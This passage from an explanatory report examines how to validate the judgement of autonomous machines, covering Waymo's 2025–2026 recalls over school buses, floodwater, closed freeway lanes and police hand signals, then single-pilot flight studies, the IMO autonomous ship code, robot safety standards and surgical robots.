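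Each feature is reasonable by itself, but the car should have ranked staying stopped for children above getting out of a bus's way. A test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have missed this fault. To catch it, engineers would have needed to keep the bus loading for 30 seconds or a minute, then compare the result with a test in which a city bus is trying to pull out and the car should move.

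Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while looking into a rise in such events. The company installed the corrected software on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The repair added the missing ranking and placed no limit on where the cars could drive. Waymo reported no collisions and 12 citations, fewer than Austin's 19 because Waymo counted only citations it had linked to this fault.

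Waymo decided on 2 December to issue a recall, after its Safety Board had also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better". He also told The Robot Report that Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. But the district said that five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo had assured it that updates would solve the problem.

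NTSB lists further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. The first was the case in which a remote assistant gave the stopped car a wrong answer. The corrected software may have worked as intended that morning, but the car still passed the bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to find out whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished the update.

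The repair may have helped even though this record looks bad. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, whereas the corrected software had been on the road for almost a year, in a growing fleet. Suppose the fleet drove seven times as far during school terms after the repair as it had before. Even if the repair had prevented 80% of incidents, there would be 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 afterwards for every one before. To know how well the repair worked, NHTSA needs the incident rate per encounter with a stopped bus and the cause of each incident.

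#### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but still drove into the water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists this as the event that led to the recall.

The car had detected the hazard, so better detection alone would not have solved the problem. It lacked an appropriate response to not knowing how deep the water was. Slowing down is right for a puddle, but a driver who can't judge the depth should stop or turn round. Many people drive into floodwater anyway, and they account for a large share of American flood deaths. The crash rate of average drivers is therefore a poor guide to what the car should have done.

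Engineers could test this with two lanes that look alike from a distance, one under 5 cm of water and the other under 50 cm. Clues such as a submerged kerb or a stranded car would distinguish them. The car passes if it stops whenever the clues don't show how deep the water is.

The interim repair was to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This is a reasonable way to narrow an ODD, since an operator can check the forecast before sending a car out. But the restriction doesn't help the car judge water that the forecast missed. NHTSA told Waymo that the company had not yet supplied a final remedy and asked for an amended report.

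#### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars entered closed parts of freeways again after a repair that included new software. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing the ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the fleet better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a passenger in one of them said the car had reached 70 mph in the construction lane and that nobody answered his calls for help.

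Waymo gave two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software had failed to recognise construction zones and had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo changed the software to address both, made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, and enabled more help from remote assistants. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

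According to Rivers, eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The three cars involved on 9 November had entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame.

At about the same time, a Waymo on Interstate 280 met a traffic break, in which police cars spread across a freeway to slow or hold the traffic behind them while someone clears a hazard. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes the car edging towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitating, then rejoining the queue after officers closed the gap. Potter dates this to 6 November, but Rivers puts it a day after the construction-zone incident, which would be the 10th.

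The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Its spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the incursions were "an imminent hazard to public safety" and had continued despite the corrective action after May. The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. On 18 November, Waymo stopped using freeways in the rest of the country too. The following day it filed the new recall, which keeps the cars off freeways while engineers work on a remedy.

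Closed lanes and traffic breaks both require a driver to understand why somebody has blocked the road. The gaps between cones or patrol cars are usually wide enough for a car, but people stay out because they know why the cones and patrol cars are there. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police because they obviously didn't want him to pass.

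The 24 motorway scenarios based on ISO 34502 would not have exposed this failure, because they vary the movements of other vehicles and contain no closures. Engineers could test for it by leaving a gap in a line of cones that closes a lane, then using the same cones to guide traffic into that lane. For the traffic break, they could compare two patrol cars spread across the lanes with two parked on the shoulder. The free space should be the same size in both scenes of each pair, so that the autonomous car can't pass the test by measuring whether it fits.

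#### An officer hidden from view

The second November recall concerns police officers directing traffic, the situation that has been hardest to test throughout. A Waymo that stops for an officer's hand signal might not stay stopped, according to 新浪汽车's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese report of NHTSA's notice. The recall affects software older than the 17 September 2026 update. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that the recall followed a collision in which the car had obeyed an officer, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Together, these accounts suggest that the car stopped as instructed, lost sight of the officer, and drove into the junction without permission.

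The task analysis of the officer's wave listed six abilities, and this failure adds a seventh, memory. The car has to remember an instruction to stop, because it still applies when a bus passes between the officer and the car. Cruise's software had a related problem in its crash, where it still needed to account for a person after the sensors had lost track of them.

A car's memory of an officer's signal is hard to specify, because the car must also go back to obeying the traffic lights once she has left. Software that treats "no officer visible" as "no officer present" would handle her departure correctly but fail whenever a van hid her. A tester could stage one run in which the officer signals "stop" and a van then hides her for ten seconds, and another in which she signals "stop", lets the traffic go and walks away. Repeating the first run but hiding her for two, 20 and 60 seconds would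 show how long the software retains the instruction.

There had been earlier signs of trouble. San Francisco's firefighters already had a procedure for cars that didn't respond to hand signals. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a filing about a Waymo in Austin in May 2026. The car stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic, moved off after the cross traffic cleared, and was in a collision with another car. Nobody reported an injury. It is unclear whether this is the collision that led to the recall.

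Waymo finished installing a remedy on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall, so other road users learned of the fault only after the company had updated its cars. The remedy is meant to add the ability without any new limit on where the cars may drive. It is not public whether the remedy covers officers hidden for longer or two officers who take turns.

### Few injuries and fast repairs

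Waymo's defenders can fairly say that these failures did little harm, since the company reported no collisions from the school bus fault or from the closed-lane incidents of October and November. Human drivers also make the same mistakes. Surveys of American school bus drivers suggest that motorists illegally pass stopped buses roughly 40 million times a year, or about once every 80,000 miles driven. At that rate, human drivers would have illegally passed about 180 buses over the distance Waymo's cars drove in the seven weeks when they received 12 citations. The comparison is rough, because many illegal passes bring no citation and the human figure includes roads that school buses rarely use. Still, the gap is large enough that Waymo's cars may well have been better than the average driver even while they had the fault.

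However, the harm could have been worse than the record suggests. Eleven entries into closed lanes without a collision rule out only a collision risk above about 24% per entry, at 95% confidence. If the risk were 1% per entry, there would still be about a 90% chance of no collisions in eleven entries, and that record would not make the risk acceptable to road workers.

Fleet-wide repair is an advantage over human drivers. Waymo corrected more than 3,000 vehicles in 12 days, and no authority could retrain that many people so quickly. But the fault had spread the same way, through a single release that Waymo deployed broadly. A person fined for passing a school bus also tends to learn a wider lesson, such as taking more care wherever children are getting out of vehicles, whereas a software repair may change only the behaviour the engineers had in mind.

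The low number of injuries is a good reason to let the service continue while engineers repair it, and California's order is consistent with that. The order barred Waymo from freeways, where the failures kept happening, but let it keep driving on city streets, where its crash record is strong.

### Revalidating an update

An operator that has found a fault could check the repair like this:

1. Replay the recorded incidents with the old software, to confirm that the simulation reproduces the failure.
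2. State what the car failed to do in general terms, such as "stay stopped until the officer releases you".
3. Write the repair using some of the incidents, and keep the rest back.
4. Run the new software on the incidents kept back, and on new variations that other people have designed.
5. Test the opposite error, such as a car that now waits behind a parked school bus with nobody in it.
6. Repeat the older tests, because a change in one part of the software can expose a fault in another.
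7. Release the update to a few cars first, with a limit on failures that would stop the release.

Waymo told NHTSA that it had validated its school bus repair successfully and released it in stages, but the filing doesn't describe the tests.

The third and fourth steps matter because recorded incidents are weak evidence when engineers have already studied them. Suppose the new software handles all 12 of the cited encounters with school buses. Even if those were a random sample of the encounters that used to go wrong, this would show with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than

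1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 22%

of them. They are not a random sample either. They come from places where a camera or a police officer was watching, and the engineers wrote the repair to fit them. A change that made the car wait for a Texan bus with two stop arms might not work for a different bus in Atlanta, partly hidden by a lorry.

The repair also has to address more than one cause. January's incident in Austin would have counted as a success in a tally of cars that moved off to get out of the bus's way, but as a failure in a tally of cars that passed the bus. The tally of cars that passed is better for judging safety, but engineers still need the other one to find out whether their change worked.

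Most new software can also run in "shadow mode", in which a person or the older software drives and the car records what the new version would have done. This suits Waymo's freeway problem, because the company has to show California that its repair works while its driverless cars are barred from the affected roads. People could drive past real closures with the new software in shadow mode, and engineers could count how often it planned to enter one. But the car never follows the plan, so they would not learn what the software would have done next.

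After releasing a repair, the operator has to decide how long to monitor it before trusting it. Waymo's 12 citations came at about 1.7 a week. If the repair had done nothing, the chance of two weeks without a citation would have been e^(−3.4), or about 3%, so two clean weeks in term time would have been good evidence of some improvement. But a repair that left a fifth of the failures in place would produce two clean weeks about half the time, and the operator would need about nine clean weeks to rule out that many remaining failures with 95% confidence.

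Encounters in which the officer is hidden from view accumulate even more slowly on the road. On the earlier assumption of one officer every 20,000 miles, a fleet driving 16 million miles a month would meet 800. If something hides the officer in one encounter in 50, the fleet would have 16 such cases in the first month. Handling all 16 correctly would rule out only a failure rate above 17%. A team with a closed junction, a few actors and a van could stage several hundred such encounters in a week.

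## Validating judgement in aircraft, ships and other robots

Waymo's cars cover about 16 million miles a month, but nobody has a comparable record for an airliner with one pilot awake, a cargo ship with no crew or a two-legged robot in a warehouse. Regulators still have to decide what these machines may do, and they mostly limit how much judgement the machines have to exercise.

### What the second pilot does

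European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed letting one of them sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone with the autopilot on. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German researchers to study whether this would be as safe as flying with two.

Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined 25 situations, from a routine radio call to an engine failure. For each, they asked what the second pilot contributes now and what would have to replace that contribution. They drew on earlier research, interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. Their method is much like the task analysis of the officer's wave, and it can be used without a crash rate.

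*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes an experiment that tested judgement directly. On a simulated Airbus A350 flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, a passenger fell ill near Lisbon and slowly got worse. No procedure specified when to call back the resting pilot, so the lone pilot had to decide. The resting pilot returned about two minutes after the call but could not take part in any decisions for 15 minutes, to allow for grogginess after sleep.

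Pilots who called early had a lower workload than those who waited. Most participants found it hard to keep to the 15-minute rule. One pilot made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to, and the crew corrected it only after the second pilot came back. This is an example of what a second pilot can catch, but there were too few crews to estimate how often lone pilots choose badly. Software can also check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found nothing that could check every decision.

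The second pilot also notices when the first is no longer fit to fly. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, the pilot's colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect it, with an average of 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues use that average as the benchmark for a monitoring system. They found no single instrument that could detect every kind of impairment. A second pilot can see that the first is sweating or has entered something illogical, and can ask about it. If a member of the cabin crew checked every 15 minutes instead, an incapacitated pilot would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as in the simulation.

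*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident data from the 1980s in which a pilot became incapacitated 51 times on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, with all the deaths on single-pilot flights. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because accident data may leave out lone pilots who recovered in time. But given 51 recoveries in 51 cases, the chance of the other pilot failing to recover the aircraft is below about 6%, at 95% confidence.

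Medical incapacitation in flight is very rare, at 0.45 cases per 10 million flight hours. In the survey, however, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 hours, more than 40,000 times as often. The survey didn't define "subtle", and pilots mentioned fatigue more than any other impairment. Flying alone may make this worse. In the other experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, when pilots had nobody beside them to notice a problem, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

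Rutten and colleagues concluded that it is not currently possible to demonstrate an equivalent level of safety for solo cruising, though this doesn't prove that it is more dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, so better evidence may exist or may follow. The study does not bind EASA, but AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the agency has paused its work on new rules until cockpit systems are as safe as having two pilots. The two-pilot requirement remains in place as of late 2026.

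### Certifying a machine for a pilot's task

Aviation authorities normally certify equipment and license people. Engineers show that an autopilot meets its requirements, and an examiner decides whether a pilot has sound judgement. Software that makes a pilot's decisions falls under both processes, but neither fits it well. For instance, the European rules on minimum crew for large aeroplanes list command decision-making among the tasks to assess, but treat it as part of the workload. The assessment therefore shows whether one pilot has time to decide, not whether software could decide well.

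In a 2018 report for NASA, Erin Alves, Devesh Bhatt and colleagues, including Rushby, pointed out that safety arguments for aircraft automation currently rely on handing authority back to a human. If software takes over the pilot's tasks, other automation has to deal with its mistakes. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning avoids this problem by covering only systems that assist a person or work in a team with one, leaving more advanced automation for later.

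Garmin's Autoland, which American regulators first approved in 2020, makes a pilot's decisions, but only in an emergency. Designed for light aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly, it chooses an airport by weighing factors such as distance, fuel, weather and runway length, then flies there and lands. In December 2025 it landed a King Air near Denver, its first use in a real emergency.

Autoland is much easier to justify than a system for routine flights, because it usually takes over when nobody aboard can fly the aircraft. Even a mediocre choice of airport would probably save lives. If the same software chose airports on ordinary flights, it would be replacing a healthy pilot, and its maker would need far stronger evidence. For the same reason, a car that pulls over when its driver faints is easier to justify than a robotaxi.

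### The ship's master

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* for cargo ships. The code took effect on 1 July, but countries do not have to follow it yet. Under the code, software may navigate, but a human master should be responsible for the ship at all times. The master may work from a remote operations centre on land, but should be on board if anyone else is.

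| Decision | What software may do | What stays with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the voyage | Draft a route | The master approves the plan and every change to it |
| Avoiding a collision | Choose and carry out a manoeuvre | The crew or remote operators can override it immediately |
| Leaving the planned route | Detect the need and alert the master | The master approves the new plan |
| Helping people in distress | Support the rescue | The master has the duty to assist |
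| Dealing with an emergency | Put the ship into a predefined fallback state | The master and other designated people can take control |

Avoiding a collision can require as much judgement as responding to the officer at the junction. Under Rule 2 of the 1972 collision regulations, mariners are expected to depart from the other rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. The code says that automated navigation should follow the regulations and make timely manoeuvres that do not create another intolerable risk. It contains no test of whether the software can recognise when to break a rule.

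The duty to rescue people is even harder to automate. A master who hears a distress call must weigh the danger to the ship, the state of the sea and whether anyone else is closer. The code leaves this decision to the master and focuses on what an uncrewed ship would lack. Any rescue equipment on it should work without a crew, and survivors who get on board should be able to talk to the operations centre.

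#### Whether the master is really in control

Naming a responsible person is easier than giving that person real control. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves people with the hardest cases while taking away the everyday practice that would prepare them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish later used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could hardly influence.

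IMO tries to prevent this by asking that operators have ample time and information before they take over, and that their qualifications be no lower than those for equivalent work at sea. But IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) records a decision not to include separate provisions for now on how a master may delegate tasks.

Ships usually allow more time to intervene than cars. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each, from six nautical miles apart, have 12 minutes before they meet. Two cars approaching head-on at 30 mph each, from 100 metres apart, have less than four seconds. A master on land could plausibly assess the ships' situation and intervene, but nobody could do so for the cars.

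#### Evidence in stages

The code also sets out how a ship can gain approval in stages. The developer submits a preliminary design and a risk assessment, then a test plan. Once the individual systems pass their tests, the authority may issue a provisional certificate, which lets the ship operate for a limited time in a limited area while full-scale testing continues. Simulation can support these tests but should not replace them. The ship should also log enough data to reconstruct its automated decisions.

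Testers could gather useful evidence from even one ship under a provisional certificate if they counted decisions instead of miles. A ship that has to decide how to pass another vessel ten times a day would make 3,650 such decisions in a year. If reviewers found no mistakes, they could claim with 95% confidence that the ship mishandles fewer than one in about 1,200. The claim would cover only the waters and traffic in the test area, and only encounters similar to those the ship had met.

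IMO plans to do something similar for the rules themselves, with an "experience-building phase" in which countries report how the voluntary code works. The committee ran out of time in May to discuss a framework for this phase and postponed the discussion to its December 2026 session. According to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026), IMO aims to adopt a mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036. A late code would be better than one written before the evidence was available, but in the meantime each country can decide how much of the voluntary code to apply.

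### Robots near people

Industrial robots used to work behind fences, so they needed no judgement about people. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for these robots, now also covers robots that share a space with people. The 2025 edition incorporates a 2016 specification that describes two main ways to protect people.

In the first, the robot stops before anyone can reach it. The minimum distance is

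distance = person's movement while the robot reacts and stops + robot's movement while it reacts + robot's stopping distance + allowances for measurement error

Suppose a robot arm moves towards a worker at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then takes 0.3 seconds and 15 cm to stop. Engineers usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s. With 20 cm for measurement error, the robot has to start stopping when the worker is

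1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 m

away. A tester can check this with a stopwatch and a tape measure.

The second way is to allow contact but limit its force. The limits depend on the part of the body. For a steady squeeze, the 2016 specification allowed up to 140 newtons on the hand and 65 on the face. Testers measure the force with an instrument that compresses like human tissue.

Neither method requires the robot to identify why somebody has approached. The robot responds in the same way to a worker who wants to hand over a part and one who has tripped. ISO 10218 therefore calls for tests of stopping, separation, contact forces and the reliability of the controls behind them, but not of whether the robot can distinguish between these situations. This omission is sensible for a robot arm because stopping is nearly always safe and reduces production only a little.

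#### Robots that have to balance

Stopping a two-legged robot can be dangerous, because it falls over if its power is cut. A robot 1.7 m tall could hit a person standing 1.7 m away even after its emergency stop has worked as designed, so the distance in the example would have to be well over twice as long. If the robot keeps its motors running to stay upright, it can still move, and it may have to decide whether to stand, kneel or step aside, and which way to go down. Stopping can also be dangerous for a robotaxi in a junction.

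ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable. Until engineers have an accepted way to show that such robots are safe among people, the simplest solution is still to keep them apart. When Agility Robotics' two-legged Digit started work in a warehouse in Georgia in 2024, it moved containers in an area separate from the human workers.

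#### European law and the robot's decisions

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It sets general requirements and leaves most test methods to standards. An outside body must assess any machine that uses self-evolving machine learning for a safety function. An autonomous machine must stay within its defined task and movement space and record data about safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct it at any time.

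The regulation also requires such machines, where relevant, to respond to people "adequately and appropriately", including through gestures and facial expressions, and to communicate what they are going to do and why. This could cover, for example, how a delivery robot responds when a police officer waves it away from a crash. But the regulation gives no test for whether a response is appropriate, so the manufacturer and any outside assessor have to work one out.

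Of the standards, ISO 13482, for personal care robots, deals most directly with decisions. Its 2014 edition lists incorrect autonomous decisions as a separate hazard. A designer can make wrong decisions less likely or limit the harm they do. Limiting the harm is much easier to verify. Showing that a robot nearly always picks the right medicine bottle would take thousands of trials in realistic kitchens, whereas a locked cupboard can prevent the worst mistakes immediately.

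#### A surgical robot with trial data

Researchers can test some medical robots in randomised trials. In the WATER trial, which Peter Gilling and colleagues reported in 2018, 181 men with enlarged prostates had either standard surgery or treatment by a robot that removes tissue with a jet of water. On a 35-point scale, symptoms improved by about 17 points with the robot and 15 with standard surgery. The complications the researchers counted affected 26% of the men treated by the robot and 42% of those who had standard surgery.

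The trial is good evidence about outcomes, but the robot exercised very little judgement. The surgeon marked on an ultrasound image which tissue to remove and which to spare, and the robot cut along that plan. The trial therefore validated a surgeon and a robot working together, but it can't show whether software could draw the plan.

Robots that choose their own movements are at a much earlier stage. In 2025, Ji Woong Kim, Axel Krieger and colleagues reported that a robot had clipped and cut the duct and artery of all eight pig gallbladders they tried, without a surgeon's guidance. Eight trials are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. The organs were also outside the body, where they don't bleed or move with breathing.

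### What each strategy costs

| Strategy | Examples | Main cost | Where it could help in driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a person in charge | Two pilots; a ship's master | Wages, and errors when the person is tired, bored or late | A stopped car that needs advice |
| Restrict the task until little judgement remains | Robot arms; the prostate robot; Autoland | The machine does less useful work | Valet parking, fixed routes, emergency pull-over |
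| Build up evidence in stages | Provisional ship certificates; medical trials | Years of delay, and some risk to the first people involved | New cities, new software, rare encounters |

Keeping a person in charge works best when problems develop slowly and the person has something to do besides watching. In the cruise study, this safeguard weakened quickly when either condition failed, even with a highly trained pilot at the controls. For driving, this favours remote assistants who advise stopped cars over people expected to take over at speed, but only when the car requests help.

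Restricting the task gives the strongest assurance, because engineers can then test most of what remains. The European Union has taken this approach with automated valet parking. But a robotaxi's maker can't fence off a city junction, so the locked cupboard is a better model. If a car can't be sure what an officer means, it could creep forward at walking pace and give way to everything, so a wrong guess would do less harm. This would slow traffic and still sometimes annoy the officer, but testers could verify the car's speed and stopping distance.

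Staged evidence suits driving well, and companies already use it when they start with small fleets. The evidence-based licences that Tate and colleagues proposed for military systems work the same way. But each stage provides little evidence about the conditions added in the next. A year on quiet streets is poor evidence of how a car will handle stadium traffic, and a year in a sheltered fjord is poor evidence of how a ship will handle the English Channel.

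IMO's code contains another idea that would transfer easily. If an authority has approved a remote operations centre whose operators control one ship, it may need to review the assumptions behind that approval before they take on a second. American robotaxi companies can often add cars without any similar check. In the earlier power-cut example, if the company doubled its fleet from 800 to 1,600 cars and kept the same 20 remote assistants, the average wait for help would grow from five minutes to

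1,600/40 − 15 = 25 minutes

On an ordinary day, the assistants would still be idle a third of the time, and the company might see no reason to hire more.
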